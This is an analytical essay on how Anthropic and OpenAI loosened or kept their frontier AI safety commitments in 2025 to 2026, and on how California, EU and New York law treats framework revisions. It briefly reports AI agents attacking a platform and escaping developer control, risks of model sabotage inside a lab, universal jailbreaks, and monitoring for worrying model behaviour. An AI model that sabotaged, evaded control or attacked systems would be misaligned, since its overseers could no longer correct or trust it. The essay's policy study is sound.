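Version 2.2 did affect those safeguards, by narrowing the ASL-3 security standard, which describes the attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It was still applying only ASL-2 safeguards to its models at the time, and it activated ASL-3 before the end of the month, at most seventeen days later.

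Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. Its main concern about weapons was that large numbers of people might get access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights therefore added little to the risk, in Anthropic's view. For models that could automate research, its concern was sabotage by the model inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft.

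The argument is coherent, though a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic revised the standard when it did, since the company could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard in October 2024. Most likely, Anthropic examined the standard closely in May because it was about to declare the standard met. There is no public information on whether its security would have satisfied the earlier wording.

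Anthropic's change to its clause on capable insiders is the best example of a company loosening a commitment that was about to bind. The clause applied directly to the next release, stopping such insiders is expensive, and the stated reason for the change was not new. Anthropic did make the change openly, with a redline.

Anthropic followed the rest of the rule. It had committed to treating a model as though it had passed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for weapons, so the RSP required it to activate ASL-3, and it did. The company could have interpreted the ambiguous test results more favourably or removed this default first, but it did not remove the default until nine months later, in version 3.0.

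### OpenAI's rewrite and the Astra case

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini the next day. Going by the dates alone, this revision looks more suspicious than any of Anthropic's.

The clause most likely to block a release was the beta's rule against deploying a model whose risk was still above medium after safeguards. OpenAI judged that neither model reached High in any category under version 2. OpenAI had also changed the thresholds, so the models might not have passed under the beta, but no public evidence suggests that the old rule would have stopped them.

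The beta's testing duties are a better candidate for commitments loosened when they were about to bind. Under the beta, OpenAI would have had to score the models for persuasion and test versions fine-tuned for misuse. Version 2 removed the first duty and weakened the second. But according to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI had not been testing fine-tuned versions as promised, so weakening that duty probably saved it little time. OpenAI said it revised the framework because it needed to plan safeguards for more capable models. The revision came just before a release, but there is no good evidence that it removed an obstacle to that release.

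In the same revision, OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which later made the framework bind sooner. On 1 September 2026, it concluded that Astra met the lowered threshold. It had announced a rewrite of the framework two weeks earlier, when it reported the first evidence of this. Its chief executive could have approved a higher threshold before the company reached its conclusion, but OpenAI applied the existing one.

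Once OpenAI had placed Astra at Critical, the framework required it to strengthen its safeguards and to halt further development until it had specified what those safeguards should be. OpenAI set out the safeguards in the same announcement as its conclusion about Astra, so this rule may not have stopped work at all. In August, before reaching that conclusion, OpenAI had introduced stricter isolation and monitoring under new rules outside the framework.

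In this case OpenAI kept the threshold, and the threshold had consequences. The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a long delay, because the company wrote the standard when it already had a Critical model and knew which safeguards it could put in place.

### The moving threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most complicated case. The company revised the definition as its models approached the threshold, and then declared the threshold met.

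Version 2.2 had two AI R&D levels. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic then needed ASL-3 security and a written case for how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. A model reached AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI development. That required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the model's weights from theft by states.

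On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. Anthropic supplemented those judgements with a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every clearly more capable model.

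Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single threshold. The table shows how the definition changed.

| Version | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | AI R&D-4: a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher. AI R&D-5: a model can dramatically accelerate AI development |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year |
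| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Or progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, or Anthropic expects it to be, and the trend "could lead to" further acceleration |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly, and further acceleration must seem "likely" |

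Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the entry-level threshold just as the company was struggling to show that its models were below it. Under the default in version 2.2, that uncertainty could soon have required Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed.

Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required little more of Anthropic, however. ASL-3 security had been in place since May 2025, and the company's sabotage reports resembled the written case that AI R&D-4 required. The ASL-4 security required at AI R&D-5 was more demanding. In version 3.0, Anthropic made protection against strong state attackers a recommendation for the whole industry and promised only ambitious security research for itself.

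In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as it stood in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) considered it plausible that its systems could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". Whether or not it was right that one developer could not achieve the required security alone, Anthropic loosened the consequence of reaching the threshold when it thought it might be about a year away.

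The later revisions changed only the definition. In April, Anthropic added a second way for a model to meet the threshold, by replacing the company's research staff, and allowed itself to act on expected as well as observed acceleration. Both additions could make the threshold apply sooner. In July, it added two conditions that made the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

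The July revision took effect on the 8th, a week before 15 July, the cutoff date for the models covered in Anthropic's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had access to the unredacted report and other private data.

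*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two assessments. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, and thought the public report understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

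When the estimate is 1.97 and the threshold is 2, small differences in the definition can decide the outcome. The July models might have met the April definition but not the one that replaced it a week earlier, though this is unproven. Anthropic disclosed the change in its changelog and in the Risk Report, but the change made a close call easier to resolve in the company's favour.

Then, in November, Anthropic resolved the question the other way. It was revising its prospectus, a document that describes a company's risks to investors. Zinner traces the wording through three filings:

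- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

Anthropic based the last statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that it did not think this model met the threshold but was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic consider the pace of progress across models as well as the ability of a single model.

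Anthropic had also warned investors on 2 November that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing. A month later it still listed version 3.4 as current, so the text had not changed when it applied. Anthropic also read the rule in the more cautious way, using the clause on expectations to declare the threshold met before it had observed a doubling.

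But by then, meeting the threshold had few fixed consequences. Anthropic had dropped the requirement for ASL-4 security, and any duty to delay also depended on its rivals. The company must commission an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, and the November declaration concerned expected progress and did not put any current model in that class. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

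### Did Anthropic meet its own target dates?

The dates for many of Anthropic's planned safeguards are now in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic promised to try to avoid weakening goals it couldn't meet, and its archive of former goals makes it fairly easy to check whether it has weakened any. The table covers the eight dated targets that Anthropic had completed, changed or retired by 19 October 2026.

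| Target | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met: two projects had begun by 2 April |
| Complete a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Set a new goal on data retention, or announce that there won't be one | 11 May 2026 | Met on 5 May, with no new goal |
| Finish the first phase of the extreme security study | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly met |
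| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that can verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, partly met, retired on 19 October |
| Outperform the bug bounty programme at finding ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

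Anthropic met six of the eight targets on time or within about a week. The last result came from comparing its automated system with the best human attempts on eight questions and three generations of filters, 24 comparisons in all. The system won 23 and tied one. It took one or two days to do work that had taken bounty hunters weeks or months.

There are two reasons for caution. Anthropic judged its own success each time, and some targets were easy. It could have met the first target by starting a single project, and had said beforehand that it was highly confident of doing so.

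Anthropic postponed its extreme security study ten days before it was due, which fits the pattern of loosening commitments before a deadline. The company said it wanted the resources for other security work and had become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It finished most of the work by the new date, but put little effort into the physical security controls in the original plan.

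Later, on 29 July, Anthropic changed the same deadline on the Roadmap page from 15 September to 30 September and called the earlier date a typo. The May version of the page supports the explanation that this was a correction rather than an extension, because the change log at the top already gave 30 September.

Anthropic's goal on Claude's Constitution is a less favourable case. The company had promised to update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July, it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text. It called the edit a clarification, but the new rule gives it more time to publish whenever it rewrites the text well before deploying such a model. Anthropic didn't move the goal's deadline before it passed, but then retired the goal 18 days later, having met only part of it. It said it wanted to reflect on which alignment goals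 were most effective.

Anthropic's goal of reaching an "eyes on everything" state, which is still open, matters more than any of these. The company would keep central records of all its critical AI development, and AI systems would search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or by the models themselves. The RSP includes this among the safeguards that Anthropic plans for the automated research threshold. The current Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) updated in October, sets a target date of 1 January 2027, 52 days after the company declared the threshold met.

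Anthropic had expected to achieve most of its goals by the time its systems reached this level. It may still do so, since the declaration depended on models it had not yet built. But the 2023 policy required a pause if a safeguard wasn't ready when its threshold was reached, while the current policy only requires Anthropic to report the delay.

### The slowdown of November 2026

Anthropic still slowed down: on 30 November, three weeks after the declaration, Amodei announced the pause that Eadicicco reported on general releases of new advanced models. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported that the company had also delayed training. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, Anthropic moved the first stage of its next training run from November to January,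 a delay of six weeks or more, to improve its security.

The RSP did not require either step. Its closest requirement is the duty to delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, but the November declaration concerned only Anthropic's own progress. Amodei described the company's actions as "voluntary and unilateral" and hoped to formalise them over time. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This goes further than anything in the current RSP, though he still considered a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

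This delay is the strongest evidence that a company will hold back when its written commitments don't force it to. The evidence would be stronger if the delay had clearly hurt the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, and that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A longer delay, or one that let a rival move ahead, would be a harder test.

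If Anthropic meets the deadline for its "eyes on everything" goal, the monitoring will be ready around the new training date. But the RSP doesn't require training to wait for the monitoring, so Anthropic could start training in January even if the monitoring is late.

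## When is loosening a commitment justified?

A company is justified in loosening a commitment when it has learned that the commitment was a mistake, not merely that it is burdensome. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP meets this standard only in part. By 2026 Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were ambiguous and that some of its rules distorted its safety work. But people who designed such policies already knew in 2023 that rivals might not stop when a careful company did, so this was not a new lesson.

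### The case for version 3.0

Anthropic's thresholds proved too ambiguous to persuade governments and other companies to act. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies, began pushing for a new RSP in February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have called for protection against state-backed attackers, which he thought impossible in that time unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models were still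 below the line. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but a company has a reason to avoid finding a danger if its policy would make that finding ruinous.

Karnofsky also thought that some rules had skewed the company's priorities. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, staff concentrated on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. He considered this a fairly good bet but worried that more ordinary security work had suffered. The requirement to resist jailbreaks worked better because it was difficult but achievable and got many teams to cooperate. He compared this to running, where people get a better time by trying to beat their own record than the world record.

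Karnofsky also argues that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by one company as an opportunity. Because the evidence of danger was so ambiguous, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he doubts that anyone can define them reliably in advance.

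Anthropic could have kept the old text until a model reached a threshold, and then used the footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a rival had none. Karnofsky thought this would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred to change the policy earlier and explain why.

### The case against it

Many critics did not want Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects their objections and thanks the company for announcing the change before breaking the old rule. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as calling the old policy unworkable. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

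Habryka objects that people had relied on the policy. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company, and that the company was ready to pause if it could not keep out state-backed hackers. When someone objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, and was not promising that they would never change.

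Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to promote voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. If he is right, some people joined Anthropic or stopped pressing for a law because of the commitments, and an honest explanation in 2026 could not undo those decisions.

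Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, conceded much of this. He wrote that the text of version 1.0 and many employees' statements made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism, though he thought Hubinger's remark was a bad example. Thomas also disclosed that staff had wide access to early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Anthropic then published versions 2.1 and 2.2, so for about a year outsiders were relying on a pause commitment that people inside the company were already considering dropping.

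The critics' strongest point is that competition was foreseeable. In 2023, METR had already considered what would happen if cautious developers slowed down and others rushed ahead. It suggested that a company might then continue, as long as it told its employees, its board and governments that it was using this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. A comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier essay with the same warning about irresponsible developers. Anthropic can fairly say that governments did less than it had hoped, but Karnofsky himself did not consider this a recent discovery.

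Competition is also the reason people wanted a promise. A company with no rivals could pause without losing much, whether or not it had promised to. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, which he saw mainly as a way to speed up safety work and test ideas for regulation. That may be what he intended, but Anthropic said in the first RSP that it would pause.

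Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could halt development, and a halt would have been hard to miss. Chris Painter of METR feared that without such thresholds, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that would alert people to it.

### Is a weaker promise better than one the company won't keep?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed Anthropic's change to its pause commitment for GovAI, were somewhat negative about it at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception for rivals, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the third option because they considered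 honesty about constraints better than a commitment the company would not follow.

They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They had already doubted that the company would pause, but deploying a model without adequate safeguards while the promise stood would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits the danger and defends going ahead will not provoke the same reaction. So the old promise had some value even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it in full.

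Researchers at GovAI also suggested commitments that Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Neither would have put the company far behind its rivals, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out. The researchers also argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without also adopting the new reports.

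### How costly is it to slow down alone?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy by saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Mowshowitz.

On 21 October, Dario Amodei answered Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine criticisms of Anthropic, including the loss of the pause commitment. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei listed nine decisions he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought this delay had probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months. He described the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which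 Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and so raises standards elsewhere. Amodei wrote in November that this works better if the company is in the lead, but still works to some extent if it is not.

On the RSP, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's defence as saying that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei's nine examples support this up to a point, because they show Anthropic making sacrifices it could have avoided. But Anthropic made those decisions as each situation arose, so they can't show that it would keep a promise made years earlier if doing so required a sacrifice.

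The Mythos example also weakens the argument that a company achieves nothing by delaying unilaterally. Anthropic gave up part of its lead and used the time to improve its safeguards. But it kept developing models during those months and let selected partners use Mythos, so this was much less than a pause.

A few hours after Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run in November, OpenAI's leaders wrote that their company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. So at least one major rival was willing to slow down too, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's delay caused OpenAI's or that companies further behind would do the same.

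When a company delays alone, the harm to its competitive position depends on how long the delay lasts. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Under those conditions, a company can survive a six-week delay but would probably lose its place at the frontier if it paused for several years. Competition is therefore a good reason not to promise a pause of unlimited length, but a weaker reason not to promise a delay of fixed length.

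Anthropic appears willing to do less alone than it would ask of all companies. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. According to Nolan, Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, about a fifth as long.

In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. A six-week delay probably doesn't qualify, especially since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and an extension would be stronger evidence.

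### Why a good promise becomes tempting to break

Economists call the problem that worries the critics *time inconsistency*. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce beforehand but stops being attractive when it is time to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using the example of a flood plain. A government doesn't want people to build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best thing to do. People can foresee this, so they build anyway, and the government ends up paying for defences it could have avoided if it had been unable to change its policy.

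A company that promises to pause can gain trust and recruit more easily, and its rivals may follow. By the time a model reaches the threshold for pausing, the company already has most of these benefits, and the pause itself seems only to hurt it. The company may then want to drop the promise even if it has learned nothing new. Outsiders who expect this will give the promise little weight, so even a company that means to keep its word will find it hard to convince them.

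Forbidding a company to change its rule assumes that the rule is right. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), by Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, studies this problem using the example of a person deciding how much to save. The person expects to learn more about their future needs, which is a reason to stay flexible, but also expects to be tempted to overspend, which is a reason to lock the money away. Nobody else can tell whether a wish to spend comes from need or temptation.

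"Commitment vs. Flexibility" shows that the best arrangement for someone who expects to be tempted to overspend always includes a minimum level of savings. Under certain conditions, that minimum is the only rule needed, and the person can otherwise choose freely. The minimum protects against temptation, but it will sometimes prevent worthwhile spending.

An AI company is in a similar position. It learns about risks as it goes, it is tempted to keep up with its rivals, and outsiders have trouble telling which of these prompted a revision. This suggests requiring minimum safeguards that the company cannot weaken and leaving it discretion beyond them. Version 3.0 somewhat resembles this arrangement, because Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against known weapons and leaves itself more freedom over future protections. However, the saver in the model can't lower the minimum,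 while Anthropic's board can amend the RSP. Anthropic's minimum also consists of measures it had already taken, so it does little to restrain the company when more dangerous models arrive.

### Comparing the costs of fixed and flexible rules

A company deciding whether to change a rule has to weigh two possible mistakes, keeping a bad rule and dropping a good one.

- cost of a fixed rule = chance that the rule is mistaken × harm of keeping it
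- cost of free revision = chance that the rule is sound but the company drops it under pressure × harm of dropping it

The numbers below are invented. To keep the comparison simple, we assume that keeping a mistaken rule always does 20 units of harm and dropping a sound one always does 30.

| Invented rule | Chance it is mistaken | Cost if fixed | Chance it is sound but dropped | Cost if freely revisable | Better choice |
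|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge all future models by these five test tasks | 50% | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 10% | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | Free revision |
| Keep the filters against known biological weapons switched on | 10% | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 40% | 0.4 × 30 = 12 | Fixed rule |

A company should be free to replace its test tasks, because they are likely to go out of date and it gains little by dropping a good one. Filters address a danger that people already understand. They also annoy customers and cost money, so a company is more likely to drop them for bad reasons than it is to drop test tasks.

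A promise to pause until a model's weights are safe from theft by states is harder to judge, because the chance that it is mistaken and the chance that the company drops a sound promise are both high. Suppose the first chance is 50% and the second is 40%. The expected loss is 10 under a fixed rule and 12 under free revision, so a small change in either estimate could change which is better. This may be why well-informed people disagree about version 3.0. Karnofsky thinks it very likely that a detailed promise about future models will turn out to be wrong, while the critics think it very likely that a company will abandon a good one.

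The calculation leaves out what people who relied on a rule lose when the company drops it, even if the company is right to do so. Revising freely therefore does more harm than the calculation shows. A company can also take a middle course, allowing revisions but making them slow or difficult.

### How to tell learning from convenience

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can examine the reasons it gives and ask whether those reasons justify the change it made.

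A good reason for loosening a commitment usually rests on evidence the company did not have when it made the commitment. Anthropic's finding that models could pass its biology tests without clearly being dangerous qualifies, as does Karnofsky's account of the pressure to declare models safe. The argument about competition does not qualify. The claim that one company can't protect its models from the strongest states also fails, at least for Karnofsky, who says he already believed this about short timescales when he first promoted these policies. Version 2.2 of the RSP, which narrowed the security standard, is even harder to justify on this basis because Anthropic's stated reason was not new.

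The company should also be willing to follow the same reasoning when it leads to a stricter rule. If thresholds are ambiguous, a company might need to act earlier, since a model could be more dangerous than it appears in tests. Anthropic did this when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but in version 3.0 it dropped the rule that had required this caution. It could have kept the rule and still eased the pressure Karnofsky described, because crossing a threshold no longer triggered a pause. Treating doubtful cases as crossed would therefore have been much less burdensome. Likewise, if Anthropic loosened its policy because rivals would not slow down, OpenAI's matching delay is a reason to consider promising more.

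A company that loosens a commitment should put something in its place that serves the same purpose. Anthropic's Roadmap partly replaces the pressure to build safeguards in time, and the public learns more about unreleased models from its Risk Reports than it did under the old policy. But neither prevents Anthropic from going ahead with a model whose safeguards are inadequate. When Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in 2024, by comparison, it also took on the burden of proof, so an inconclusive result still had consequences.

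Finally, it matters how close the commitment was to taking effect. Version 3.0 does fairly well here, because Karnofsky had argued for the change for a year and Anthropic made it before any model had clearly reached the thresholds with the most demanding requirements. That is better than waiting until a finished model depends on the decision. But an early change can still be convenient if the company expects those requirements to take effect, and Anthropic's leaders thought that might happen in less than two years.

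## What does the law require when a framework is revised?

California and the European Union require companies to explain material changes to their frameworks, and New York will start regulating frameworks in January 2027. None of the three prohibits companies from loosening their commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI meet their legal duties through separate compliance documents, so the rules probably did not apply when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

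### California's thirty-day rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for these models. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and updates to the framework.

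The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. As Zhu points out, the Act doesn't define a material modification. It also sets no standard for the justification, so a company could presumably justify a change by saying that its competitors do less. The company doesn't have to list its changes or keep the old version online. It must keep information for five years only if it has redacted that information from a published document.

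A new rule could therefore apply inside a company for almost a month before the public sees it. Suppose a company deletes a security requirement on 1 March, starts training a model on 5 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The company has met the deadline, but the Act doesn't make clear which version it had to follow on 5 March. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point, because Anthropic promises to publish any new version by the day it takes effect.

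A company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, or fails to report a serious incident. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, though the Attorney General could allege several violations.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable while they remain in its framework, but the company can amend the framework before departing from them. The law comes closest to setting a minimum with its list of ten subjects that a framework must address. A company could raise its thresholds and still comply, but it probably couldn't delete them all.

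The Act may do more to restrain how companies describe their revisions. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company knowingly presented a major loosening as a tightening, the Attorney General could argue that it had broken this rule. The rule isn't limited to statements in the legally required framework, so it should also cover voluntary frameworks and announcements.

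SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report violations to the Attorney General. These reports matter because outsiders can rarely detect violations.

### The European Code and New York's law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Zhu, companies that sign it must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and attach a changelog to each update, stating how and why the framework changed. They must give the update to the AI Office within five business days.

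This is faster than California's rule and requires more detail, but the public may see less of the result. OpenAI calls its compliance document a "publicly available summary" of the framework it maintains under the Code.

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, gained the power a year later to fine these developers for breaching the Act, though not for breaching the Code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

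The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office could therefore object to a revised framework if it thought the new safeguards were too weak to meet that duty. California's Attorney General has no similar power under SB 53, which lets each company decide how strong its safeguards should be.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

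From then on, large developers must publish and follow frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version of the act uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts.

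Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that New York's amended RAISE Act closely tracks California's law in many respects, so its duties on revision will probably be similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains one difference: a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. If that power covers revisions, the office could settle questions that California left open, such as which changes are material.

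### Has any case turned on a revision?

No public case appears to have been about a framework revision. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments, not that it had changed them improperly. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

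In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The lawsuit followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

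The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The allegations are unproven and concern OpenAI's conduct and public assurances rather than a framework revision. But the suit suggests that calling a document voluntary doesn't exempt a company's safety claims from the law.

xAI's revision of June 2026 raises the question of SB 53's thirty-day rule more directly. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it and found no published explanation. If this document is xAI's framework under SB 53, and the changes amount to a material modification, the company owed the public a justification by 30 July. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and there is no sign of a case about it.

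### Which document does the law reach?

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it maintains under the Act. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, and Anthropic's appears to be the Frontier Compliance Framework, first issued in December 2025. Anthropic's RSP is less clearly separate from the law than the label "voluntary" suggests, because Anthropic writes that it "may serve some regulatory requirements". The company uses separate documents where the law requires something more or different.

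SB 53 and Anthropic's RSP define catastrophe differently. The law covers certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic uses the term for much larger dangers, such as threats to human existence.

OpenAI describes its compliance document as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. The two documents share some thresholds. For example, the compliance document's highest tier for cyberattacks closely follows the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. But the compliance document also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework about a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no detailed tiers for it.

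On the other hand, the compliance document has no explicit counterpart to the voluntary Preparedness Framework's rule that OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the necessary safeguards. That rule could be one of OpenAI's most expensive promises to keep. The Attorney General might still argue that the law also covers parts of the Preparedness Framework, since the compliance document refers readers to it for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

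The two documents also have different amendment procedures. Several senior officials and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to the compliance document, and OpenAI's legal department oversees the process. The company presents material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but OpenAI doesn't say whether either can reject them. It promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days. This goes slightly beyond SB 53, which requires only the new text and a justification.

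Anthropic makes a similar promise, and its compliance changelog shows how changes carry over from one document to the other. The table pairs three RSP changes with the changelog entries that appear to match them.

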